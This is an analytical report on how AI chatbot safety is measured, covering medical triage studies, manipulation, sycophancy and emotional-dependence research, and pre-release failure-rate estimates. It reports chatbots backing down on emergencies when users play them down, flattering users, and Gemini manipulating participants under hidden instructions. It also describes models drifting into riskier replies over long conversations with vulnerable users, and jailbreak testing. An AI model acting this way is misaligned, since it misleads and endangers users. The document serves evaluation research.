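OpenAI told reporters that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Digital Health Insights reported that the company also argued it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. This objection has some merit, because the researchers' prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message and ask no questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the written cases do, so performance in real use is unlikely to be better.

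In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. They gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the reference version of each case, in which the patient is a white man and there is no obstacle to care or misleading opinion. They kept the medical facts the same and changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both. A doctor checked the rewritten questions, and two language models assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

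| Question and answer | Emergencies under-triaged | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's own style, one letter | 21% | 84.4% |

The rate of missed emergencies tripled between the first row and the third, but overall accuracy hardly changed because only four of the 60 cases were emergencies.

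The graders assigned the level "within 24 to 48 hours" to every free-text answer that counted as a miss, although the models had mostly told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, get care the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The four-level scale has no option for such an answer, so the graders had to round it up or down, and they rounded down. Much of the 50% is therefore an artefact of the scale. Still, if the asthma patient did need an emergency department, "urgent care within hours" was worse advice than "go now". Three doctors in the original study agreed that he did, while the doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that this was the only defensible view.

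In about 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. This supports OpenAI's point that a single exchange is an incomplete test.

The size and direction of the format's effect depend on the model and the case, so a letter-based score can't be corrected by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 25 free-text answers and in 4 of the 25 letter answers. Both Claude models answered correctly all 50 times.

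These results refute the idea that AI chatbots in general miss about half of emergencies, but not what Ramaswamy and colleagues found about ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Both teams used the same prompt for the 52% and 17% figures, so the format cannot explain the gap. It must come from the differences between ChatGPT Health and the six models, from the 15 other versions of each case, or from chance.

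Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, using only the reference versions. On those, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency out of four, and 25% is not far from 17%. But this comparison overstates how well ChatGPT Health did on asthma. Of the 16 versions of the asthma case without test results, it got only the reference version right. Its poor record on asthma stands, at least for the January product with that prompt. OpenAI has since announced a new feature called Health in ChatGPT, as described in CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, so the record may not apply to what people use now.

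### Psychiatric emergencies and excess caution

In psychiatry, most current models tend to rate cases as more urgent than they are. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 112 written cases, spread evenly across four levels of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 responses to emergency cases (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time by advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The models that reported their confidence rated it high in all 23 misses, so a developer could not have used it to catch them.

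Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The models did worst on patients who should see someone within a week, classifying only 20% of them correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four levels. The models that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to overstate the urgency of other cases the most. The models ranked cases by urgency in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. A developer can therefore reduce under-triage by shifting a threshold, without making the model better at telling sick patients from well ones.

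Unlike Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the format made little difference. When they dropped the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the models recognised 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before. This may be because the messages were long (a median of 564 words) and contained every fact needed for the decision, which few people in a crisis would supply.

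The study also lacked a perfect standard to measure against. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, and on average any two agreed on the level 63% of the time. When the analysis is limited to cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians called an emergency, the under-triage rate rises from 5.5% to 8.1%. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells health chatbots and paid for the clinicians' ratings, though the UK AI Security Institute funded the study itself.

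Weilnhammer and colleagues also mention that OpenEvidence, an AI assistant for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies among the cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote. It under-triaged a quarter of the emergencies described by symptoms only and none of those that included test results. Adding test results had not helped ChatGPT Health with emergencies, so a rate measured on one product is a poor guide to the rate for another.

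### Graded conversations

Besides getting triage right, a good reply to a medical question should be accurate, clear and suited to the person asking, and there is usually more than one way to write it. For this reason, HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, grades free-text replies. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, written with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the reply.

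For every conversation, doctors wrote a checklist of what a reply should and should not contain. The checklists have 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty, as TechRound explained. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

A checklist score can hide a dangerous reply. Suppose a checklist for chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for asking about medication, 4 for explaining possible causes and 2 for plain language. A reply that says only "call an ambulance now" and a thorough, readable reply that never mentions an ambulance would both score 10 out of 20, or 0.5, even though the first could save the user's life and the second could be fatal. Penalties for harmful advice help only if the doctors who wrote the checklist foresaw the particular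 mistake.

HealthBench scores are also hard to convert into estimates of harm. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a paper on a commercial assistant for doctors, reports that the assistant scored 0.68 on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations, while GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 0.40 to 0.46. A developer could not work out from even the higher score how many patients get advice that could injure them.

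HealthBench Professional, its successor, covers questions from clinicians. OpenAI selected 525 difficult conversations from 15,079, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on another diagnostic system. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so the scoring adjusts for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. The benchmark is better suited to testing a tool for doctors than a public chatbot, because a doctor knows which details to give and can spot a bad answer. OpenAI nevertheless uses it, among other tests, to show that ChatGPT's free model has improved. *MDIA* notes that a company has a conflict of interest when it both sells models and supplies the benchmark, and recommends treating such scores as technical evidence, not as a substitute for clinical trials.

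ChatGPT Health itself illustrates the gap. OpenAI developed it alongside HealthBench, which includes emergency cases, and it still failed on asthma.

OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors. It asked doctors to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of doctors then judged 3,500 replies. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users got in May 2026, above the doctors' replies. It also found that the model was less likely than the doctors to miss warning signs or fail to ask for needed context. The comparison provides a useful human baseline, which Ramaswamy and colleagues did not have. But doctors can normally examine a patient and keep asking questions, rather than typing a single reply to a stranger. OpenAI also chose the questions and the criteria.

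OpenAI reported that, in real traffic, the share of health replies its own automated monitors flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. It again gave no starting rate.

### Longer conversations can make advice worse

Follow-up questions should often improve a chatbot's medical advice, as OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT Health assumes, because they give the model more information. But a longer conversation also gives the user more chances to talk the model out of good advice. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) studied three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. They ran each chatbot on MedGemma, a medical model, and on either ChatGPT or Claude. Another language model played the patients in conversations of up to ten turns.

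With both types of model, the chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the patient played down the symptoms without adding any medical information. A test that ends after the first reply would miss these failures. One chatbot agreed with a pregnant woman that her bleeding was not a problem because it had followed intercourse. Another agreed that a mother could wait until morning with a child who had an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis.

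The simulated patients were deliberately difficult, so these conversations don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The lead authors work for UserTrace, which makes the testing tool. The finding is still a good reason to test more than one turn before accepting that conversation makes a chatbot safer.

### People using chatbots

A chatbot that gives good advice can still fail a patient who leaves out an important symptom or ignores the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined being the patient in everyday medical scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the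 ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

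| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

After talking to the models, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right course of action. The control group was about as good at choosing what to do but significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of the chatbot users. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was.

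Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something the model needed. When the models mentioned the right condition, they usually mentioned wrong ones too. On average they suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

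Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models mostly passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of participants got the answer right. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their performance on a scenario showed no relationship with real people's performance on it. This is a problem for developers who hope to replace human testers with simulated patients. A simulation can still find failures worth fixing, as it did for Mittal and colleagues, but this one did not show how often real users would be misled.

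The participants were not ill or frightened, and their choices had no consequences for them. The experiment also ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. The studies of ChatGPT Health and of the six models in four formats used newer models. The study of psychiatric emergencies did too, except for GPT-4o, one of its 15 models. OpenAI's comparison with doctors included GPT-5.5 Instant. But in none of these studies did a patient or a member of the public talk to the models. OpenAI's comparison suggests that models have become better at answering complete questions, but Bean and colleagues found that most of the failures occurred elsewhere. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but only a similar trial with that model could confirm it.

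### A trial with clinicians in Kenya

The best evidence of how medical AI affects actual patients comes from a setting where a professional uses the AI while treating them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The patients were treated by clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers an assistant based on GPT-4o and left 51 without it. The trial was cluster-randomised, because all of an officer's patients fell into the same group. The assistant read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

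The researchers analysed 9,347 visits. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result changed with the adjustment, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. But independent doctors rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes better.

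The assistant did not appear to cause serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients.

This result doesn't carry over to people using a chatbot alone, for several reasons. The officer examined the patient, decided which facts to record and could reject the advice. Patients never saw the assistant's output. Expert reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but an officer could stop such advice before it reached the patient. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, the group for whom ChatGPT Health's errors were most dangerous. Everyone in the trial had already come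 to a clinic, whereas a public chatbot often has to advise people on whether to go at all.

### A release metric for medical advice

Before releasing a new model, a developer should report under-triage and over-triage together, because it can reduce either one by accepting more of the other. It then needs a severity weight, *w*, for how many needless emergency visits are as bad as one missed emergency:

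total cost = *w* × missed emergencies + needless emergency visits

Suppose 10,000 people ask about symptoms and 100 of them have an emergency. Suppose also that model A misses 5% of the emergencies and sends 10% of everyone else to hospital, while model B misses 2% and sends 30%.

| | Missed emergencies | Needless emergency visits |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 990 |
| Model B | 2 | 2,970 |

Model B misses three fewer emergencies but leads to 1,980 more needless visits, so it is the better choice only if a missed emergency is more than 660 times as bad as a needless visit. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had an emergency, that threshold would be 60 times. The choice between the models therefore depends on how common emergencies are among the product's own users, which the developer has to estimate from real conversations. A single weight for all missed emergencies is also too crude, since a missed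 stroke is worse than a missed fracture. Doctors and patients should help set the weights, and the developer should publish them before it sees the results.

The test has to include varied emergencies. Sixteen versions of each of four cases provide less information than 64 different cases, and even a test of 64 different emergencies with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%. The scale needs a level for same-day care. Testers should allow questions from the model and give scripted answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, and some of the scripted patients should play down their symptoms. If the result changes a lot with the format, the developer should report the range instead of the most flattering figure.

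These tests can screen out bad models, but a developer should also run a trial with members of the public before a major release. Cost is not a serious obstacle. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £3,000 in total, and collected their data in under two months. A developer could randomly assign people to the new model, the current one or whatever they would normally use, and compare their decisions.

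The last of those groups matters because advice can be flawed and still be better than the alternative. About 70% of ChatGPT's health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Digital Health Insights. For someone with a feverish child at three in the morning, the alternative is often a web search or waiting until the clinic opens. A developer should measure the chatbot against that. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used their own methods did at least as well as those with a chatbot.

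## Measuring manipulation, flattery and dependence

Testers can check medical advice against the patient's condition. Manipulation is harder to grade because the same words can be honest encouragement to one person and undue pressure on another, and people often enjoy hearing them.

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two main forms. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that people can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Sycophancy is undeserved agreement or flattery, and it often leaves people's existing beliefs unchanged. Emotional dependence is a condition of the user rather than a feature of an answer. OpenAI looks for signs that a user is exclusively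 attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has quarrelled with her sister over money and may cut off contact. The chatbot replies that she is right to protect herself, that her sister sounds selfish and that it will always be there to listen. The reply is persuasive if it makes her more likely to break with her sister. It is sycophantic if the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with the sister. It is debatable whether the reply is manipulative, because the chatbot disparages the sister after hearing only one side but may just be repeating what the woman said. One reply can't show whether she is becoming dependent on the chatbot, which would emerge over weeks if she began turning to it instead of to friends and family.

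Testers need different data to measure manipulation, flattery and dependence. A transcript can show flattery or a manipulative tactic, sometimes in a single answer. To learn whether an answer persuaded someone, testers need that person's opinion before and after reading it. To detect dependence, they have to observe the same people repeatedly.

### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

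Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or actions afterwards. A model that often tried to scare people but rarely influenced them would have high propensity and low efficacy.

Nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their opinion of a public policy, or their preference between two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third of them then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to steer them towards one option. The instructions also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent facts.

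Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers later told participants this.

To measure propensity, a second language model checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning a group of people. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. For efficacy, the published counts give the share of people who started out opposed to Gemini's goal, or to the cards, and switched sides:

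| Topic | Read cards | Gemini with only a goal | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative tactic, but they changed the minds of only about three more people in every hundred. That difference could be due to chance, as could the three-point difference for investment funds. Supplements were the only topic on which the instructions clearly increased the number of people who switched. A developer that counted only tactics would have greatly overestimated how much the instructions increased Gemini's influence on people's views of public policy, and one that measured only changes of opinion would have missed most of the difference in how Gemini behaved.

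Gemini had a harder comparison to beat on health, because the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the cards on the other topics. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about supplements, which the researchers think may be due to its safety training on health. Its lower efficacy on health therefore doesn't show that people are safer from manipulation on that topic.

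Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to end up agreeing with Gemini when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to agree when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mostly when people were already resisting.

Both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal, so neither resembles an ordinary chatbot. The closest test to ordinary use was a set of conversations with simulated users in which the researchers asked Gemini only to help the user reach a decision. The grader flagged manipulative tactics in 1.9% of those replies, against 22.3% when Gemini had a goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. Most of the 1.9% may be false alarms. The grader was right 95% of the time on clear-cut examples, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the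 innocent ones.

On borderline examples, the grader matched human labels only 57% of the time. Experts agreed slightly with the grader (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and no better than chance with ordinary people (−0.05). This is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the grader is closer to expert opinion, because 0.15 is very low and the experts labelled only a few examples. A developer could reasonably use such a grader to compare two versions of a model, but not to claim that a certain percentage of a model's answers are manipulative.

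In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) explains that Google DeepMind checks its own models for manipulation with tests based on these studies. It has also added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. King cautions that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### Why persuasive power is not manipulation

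A model may change many people's minds simply by giving good arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on a British political issue, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

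| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

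The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

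This is evidence of persuasive power, but it doesn't by itself show manipulation, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people by giving them information. Someone who changes their mind after hearing 37 true and relevant facts has been given reasons, even if a human could not have typed them in time. Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also includes people whom Gemini persuaded honestly.

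Accuracy varied widely between models, though, and some were far less accurate than the human persuaders. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when someone was misleading them, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A persuader could also get around people's judgement without appealing to fear, by making more claims than anyone has time to check. To tell honest persuasion from manipulation, a tester would have to check the claims and the tactics as well as the change in opinion.

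In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore seems to have little lasting influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects build up in people who use a chatbot every day.

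### Testing for flattery

A compliment is sycophantic only if the user did not deserve it, so a tester often can't tell from one friendly reply whether the chatbot is being sycophantic. A better method is to change who is asking, or what they seem to believe, while keeping the facts the same. If the answer changes, the chatbot is responding to the person instead of the facts.

In the sisters' quarrel, the tester would give the chatbot the same events twice, once as told by each sister. Suppose the tester does this with 100 quarrels, and the chatbot sides with the first sister in 80 of her accounts and with the second in 75 of hers. It must have sided with both sisters in at least 55 quarrels, because 80 + 75 − 100 = 55. The tester can count these as failures without deciding who was right.

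Medical testers have used this approach. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a friend's dismissive remark, and Mittal and colleagues simulated patients who played down their symptoms. The user must not add new facts, since a chatbot should change its advice when it learns something new. A fair test should also include users who rightly correct the chatbot, because otherwise a model that never admits a mistake would score best.

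Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests single replies for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to keep users talking. They point out that such benchmarks cannot show whether a person changes their mind, because no person takes part. To find out how flattery affects users' judgement, a developer could randomly assign people to a flattering or a candid version of the same model and compare their later decisions.

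Developers' claims are often too vague to check. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses to mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It also said GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reduced unhealthy emotional reliance, but gave no figures for either.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from real conversations that 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The groups overlap, so the shares can't be added together.

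To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. Mental health experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used them to search its traffic, and said it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

When conditions are this rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose that 700 out of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 560 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The company would report a share of 0.16% when the true share is 0.07%, and nearly two-thirds of the people flagged would show no such signs. A detector that missed most cases and raised few false alarms would produce an estimate that is too low.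 OpenAI's post gives neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate of its detectors, so readers can't tell whether its estimates are more likely to be too high or too low.

Even perfect detection would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress, because OpenAI counted people in a single week without comparing them with similar people who did not use the product. Some people who use ChatGPT will already be psychotic or suicidal, and some may become attached to it because they were already lonely. If ChatGPT became better at helping people in crisis, more of them might use it, which would raise the share of users in distress.

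OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 improved the model's responses to emotionally reliant users, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the measure. OpenAI estimated that poor responses had fallen by about 80% in real traffic. On an automated test of difficult conversations, the share of good responses rose from 50% to 97%, so failures fell by 94%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 507 difficult responses found 42% fewer poor ones. These figures don't contradict one another, because they come from different conversations and graders, and the clinicians' comparison used a different starting model. But a press release could quote any of them as "the" improvement. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which should at least make later versions easier to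 compare.

### What a month of use can show

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) jointly studied how chatbot use affects people over time. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, they surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited another 981 people to use it daily for a month. Using voice mode made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations were also more emotional, and some included pet names or discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

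The month-long study was randomised, but participants chose how much time to spend with ChatGPT. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonelier people may have used it more, or both. The result is a reason to pay attention to heavy users, but it does not prove that cutting their use would help them.

The study was also too small to measure rare harms. If 0.15% of people show signs of strong attachment in a given week, a group of 981 would contain one or two such people. To reliably detect a 10% relative increase in that share, a developer would need about 1.1 million users in each of two randomly chosen groups. No university could recruit that many people, but OpenAI could run the test on less than 1% of its users.

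### Conversations that gradually get worse

Simulated users let testers study long conversations without putting vulnerable people at risk. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play people with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action or act as a close companion. The researchers ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each of nine chatbot models, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another language model then rated the chatbot's behaviour on 13 kinds of mental health risk, including flattery that validates unsafe ideas and invitations to become dependent.

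They were looking for what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which a response that would be kind to most people worsens a particular person's illness. For example, someone with OCD asks whether a door handle has contaminated them. The chatbot reassures them, they feel better for a moment, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again. Each reply looks harmless, so a tester who graded the replies one at a time might not find anything wrong.

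The chatbots behaved in concerning ways with almost every type of user, and their behaviour tended to get worse as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models. All nine models are now old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a chatbot today.

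The simulated users were trying to provoke bad responses and may have pushed harder as the conversation went on, which could explain some of the deterioration. But the chatbots' own replies also seem to matter. In the version published in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, and later exchanges became safer, according to the University of Oxford. Fixing the first bad reply could therefore help more than adding a safeguard that steps in only once the conversation is clearly dangerous.

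The automated ratings showed substantial agreement with those of clinicians, which makes them more trustworthy than DeepMind's ratings of borderline manipulation. But the rated transcripts involved no real users, so they can't show whether a person would become more deluded or dependent. The Oxford researchers also warn against treating the results as estimates of how often these problems occur in ordinary use. The audit is best for finding weaknesses and for comparing a candidate model with the one it would replace. It should report the 13 risks separately, because the researchers found signs that reducing one can make another worse.

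### When users like what harms them

Companies usually judge a consumer product by whether people like it and how much they use it. This works reasonably well for most faults, because a broken link or a useless answer annoys users, but it can fail completely for manipulation, flattery and dependence.

After their conversations, participants in the DeepMind experiments rated Gemini from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for how helpful and how balanced they found it:

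| Topic | Helpful: only a goal | Helpful: instructions to manipulate | Balanced: only a goal | Balanced: instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 4.25 | 4.24 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Investment funds | 3.90 | 4.06 | 3.56 | 3.47 |
| Health supplements | 2.71 | 3.16 | 2.48 | 2.64 |

People rated Gemini about as helpful on public policy when it was instructed to manipulate them as when it was not, and more helpful on the other two topics. Ratings of balance were slightly more informative, since people noticed some difference on public policy. On supplements, though, they rated the manipulative version as more balanced, even though it had changed more minds. A developer therefore could not have relied on satisfaction ratings to identify the manipulative version. Neither version was honest about its goal, so the scores do not measure how people would have rated a candid adviser.

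Feeling well informed doesn't protect people from being misled either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

A developer that chooses between versions by their approval ratings may select for flattery without meaning to. Suppose that in 5% of conversations the user is wrong about something and would prefer not to hear it. In the other 95%, a candid model and a flattering one both get a thumbs-up 80% of the time. In the difficult 5%, the candid model gets one 50% of the time and the flattering model 90%. Overall, the candid model scores 78.5% and the flattering one 80.5%. This two-point lead comes entirely from the conversations in which the flattering model failed to correct the user. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o with this kind of fault to ChatGPT users in April 2025.

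Time spent is just as ambiguous. Someone may spend two hours a day with a chatbot because it is teaching them Spanish or because they have stopped seeing their friends, and both would look like success if judged by daily use. In the MIT study, the heaviest users were the worst off on average.

Developers should still consider what users like. Adults are entitled to enjoy a chatbot's company, and for someone who is housebound it may be better than the alternatives. A cold or preachy chatbot could drive people in distress to a worse one. But approval and time spent should not count as evidence of safety. A developer should look separately at ratings for conversations in which the user was mistaken, and give more weight to measures that flattery can't improve, such as whether people made a sound decision or still endorse the advice a month later. To measure dependence, it could regularly survey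 a random sample of users, including enough of the heaviest users, about their sleep, mood and time with other people. If a new version makes those users spend longer with the chatbot while their survey answers get worse, the developer should treat the extra time as a reason to hold back the release.

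## Estimating failure rates before release

Before releasing a new or updated model, a developer needs to know how often it will fail once the public is using it. Most safety tests can't be used to estimate this rate, because they measure how a model does on a chosen set of prompts.

### Why a test score is not a rate in use

Developers often choose test prompts because they are hard. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its recent models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard tests for disallowed content, so it moved to a harder set. It still uses such tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its current flagship model, explains that the prompts come from cases that existing models were not yet handling well.

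There is no fixed factor for converting the failure rate on such prompts into a rate in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published both rates for four OpenAI models. These are the figures for hateful content:

| Model | Hard prompts failed | Failures per 100,000 answers in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
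| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

GPT-5 failed about 1,000 times as often on the hard prompts as in real use, and GPT-5.2 about 120 times as often. GPT-5.4 failed on half as many hard prompts as GPT-5 but produced hateful content more than three times as often in real use. Some of that increase may come from a change in what people asked for, which a fixed set of prompts can't reflect.

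Testing on hard prompts can also make a new model look safer than an old one when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail 1% of all questions, and their failures are independent. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model would fail almost every question and the new one would fail 1%, although neither is safer. Real models share many of their failures, so the effect is usually smaller. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It expected its earlier models to score worse than GPT-6 Astra because the attacks were designed to defeat those earlier models.

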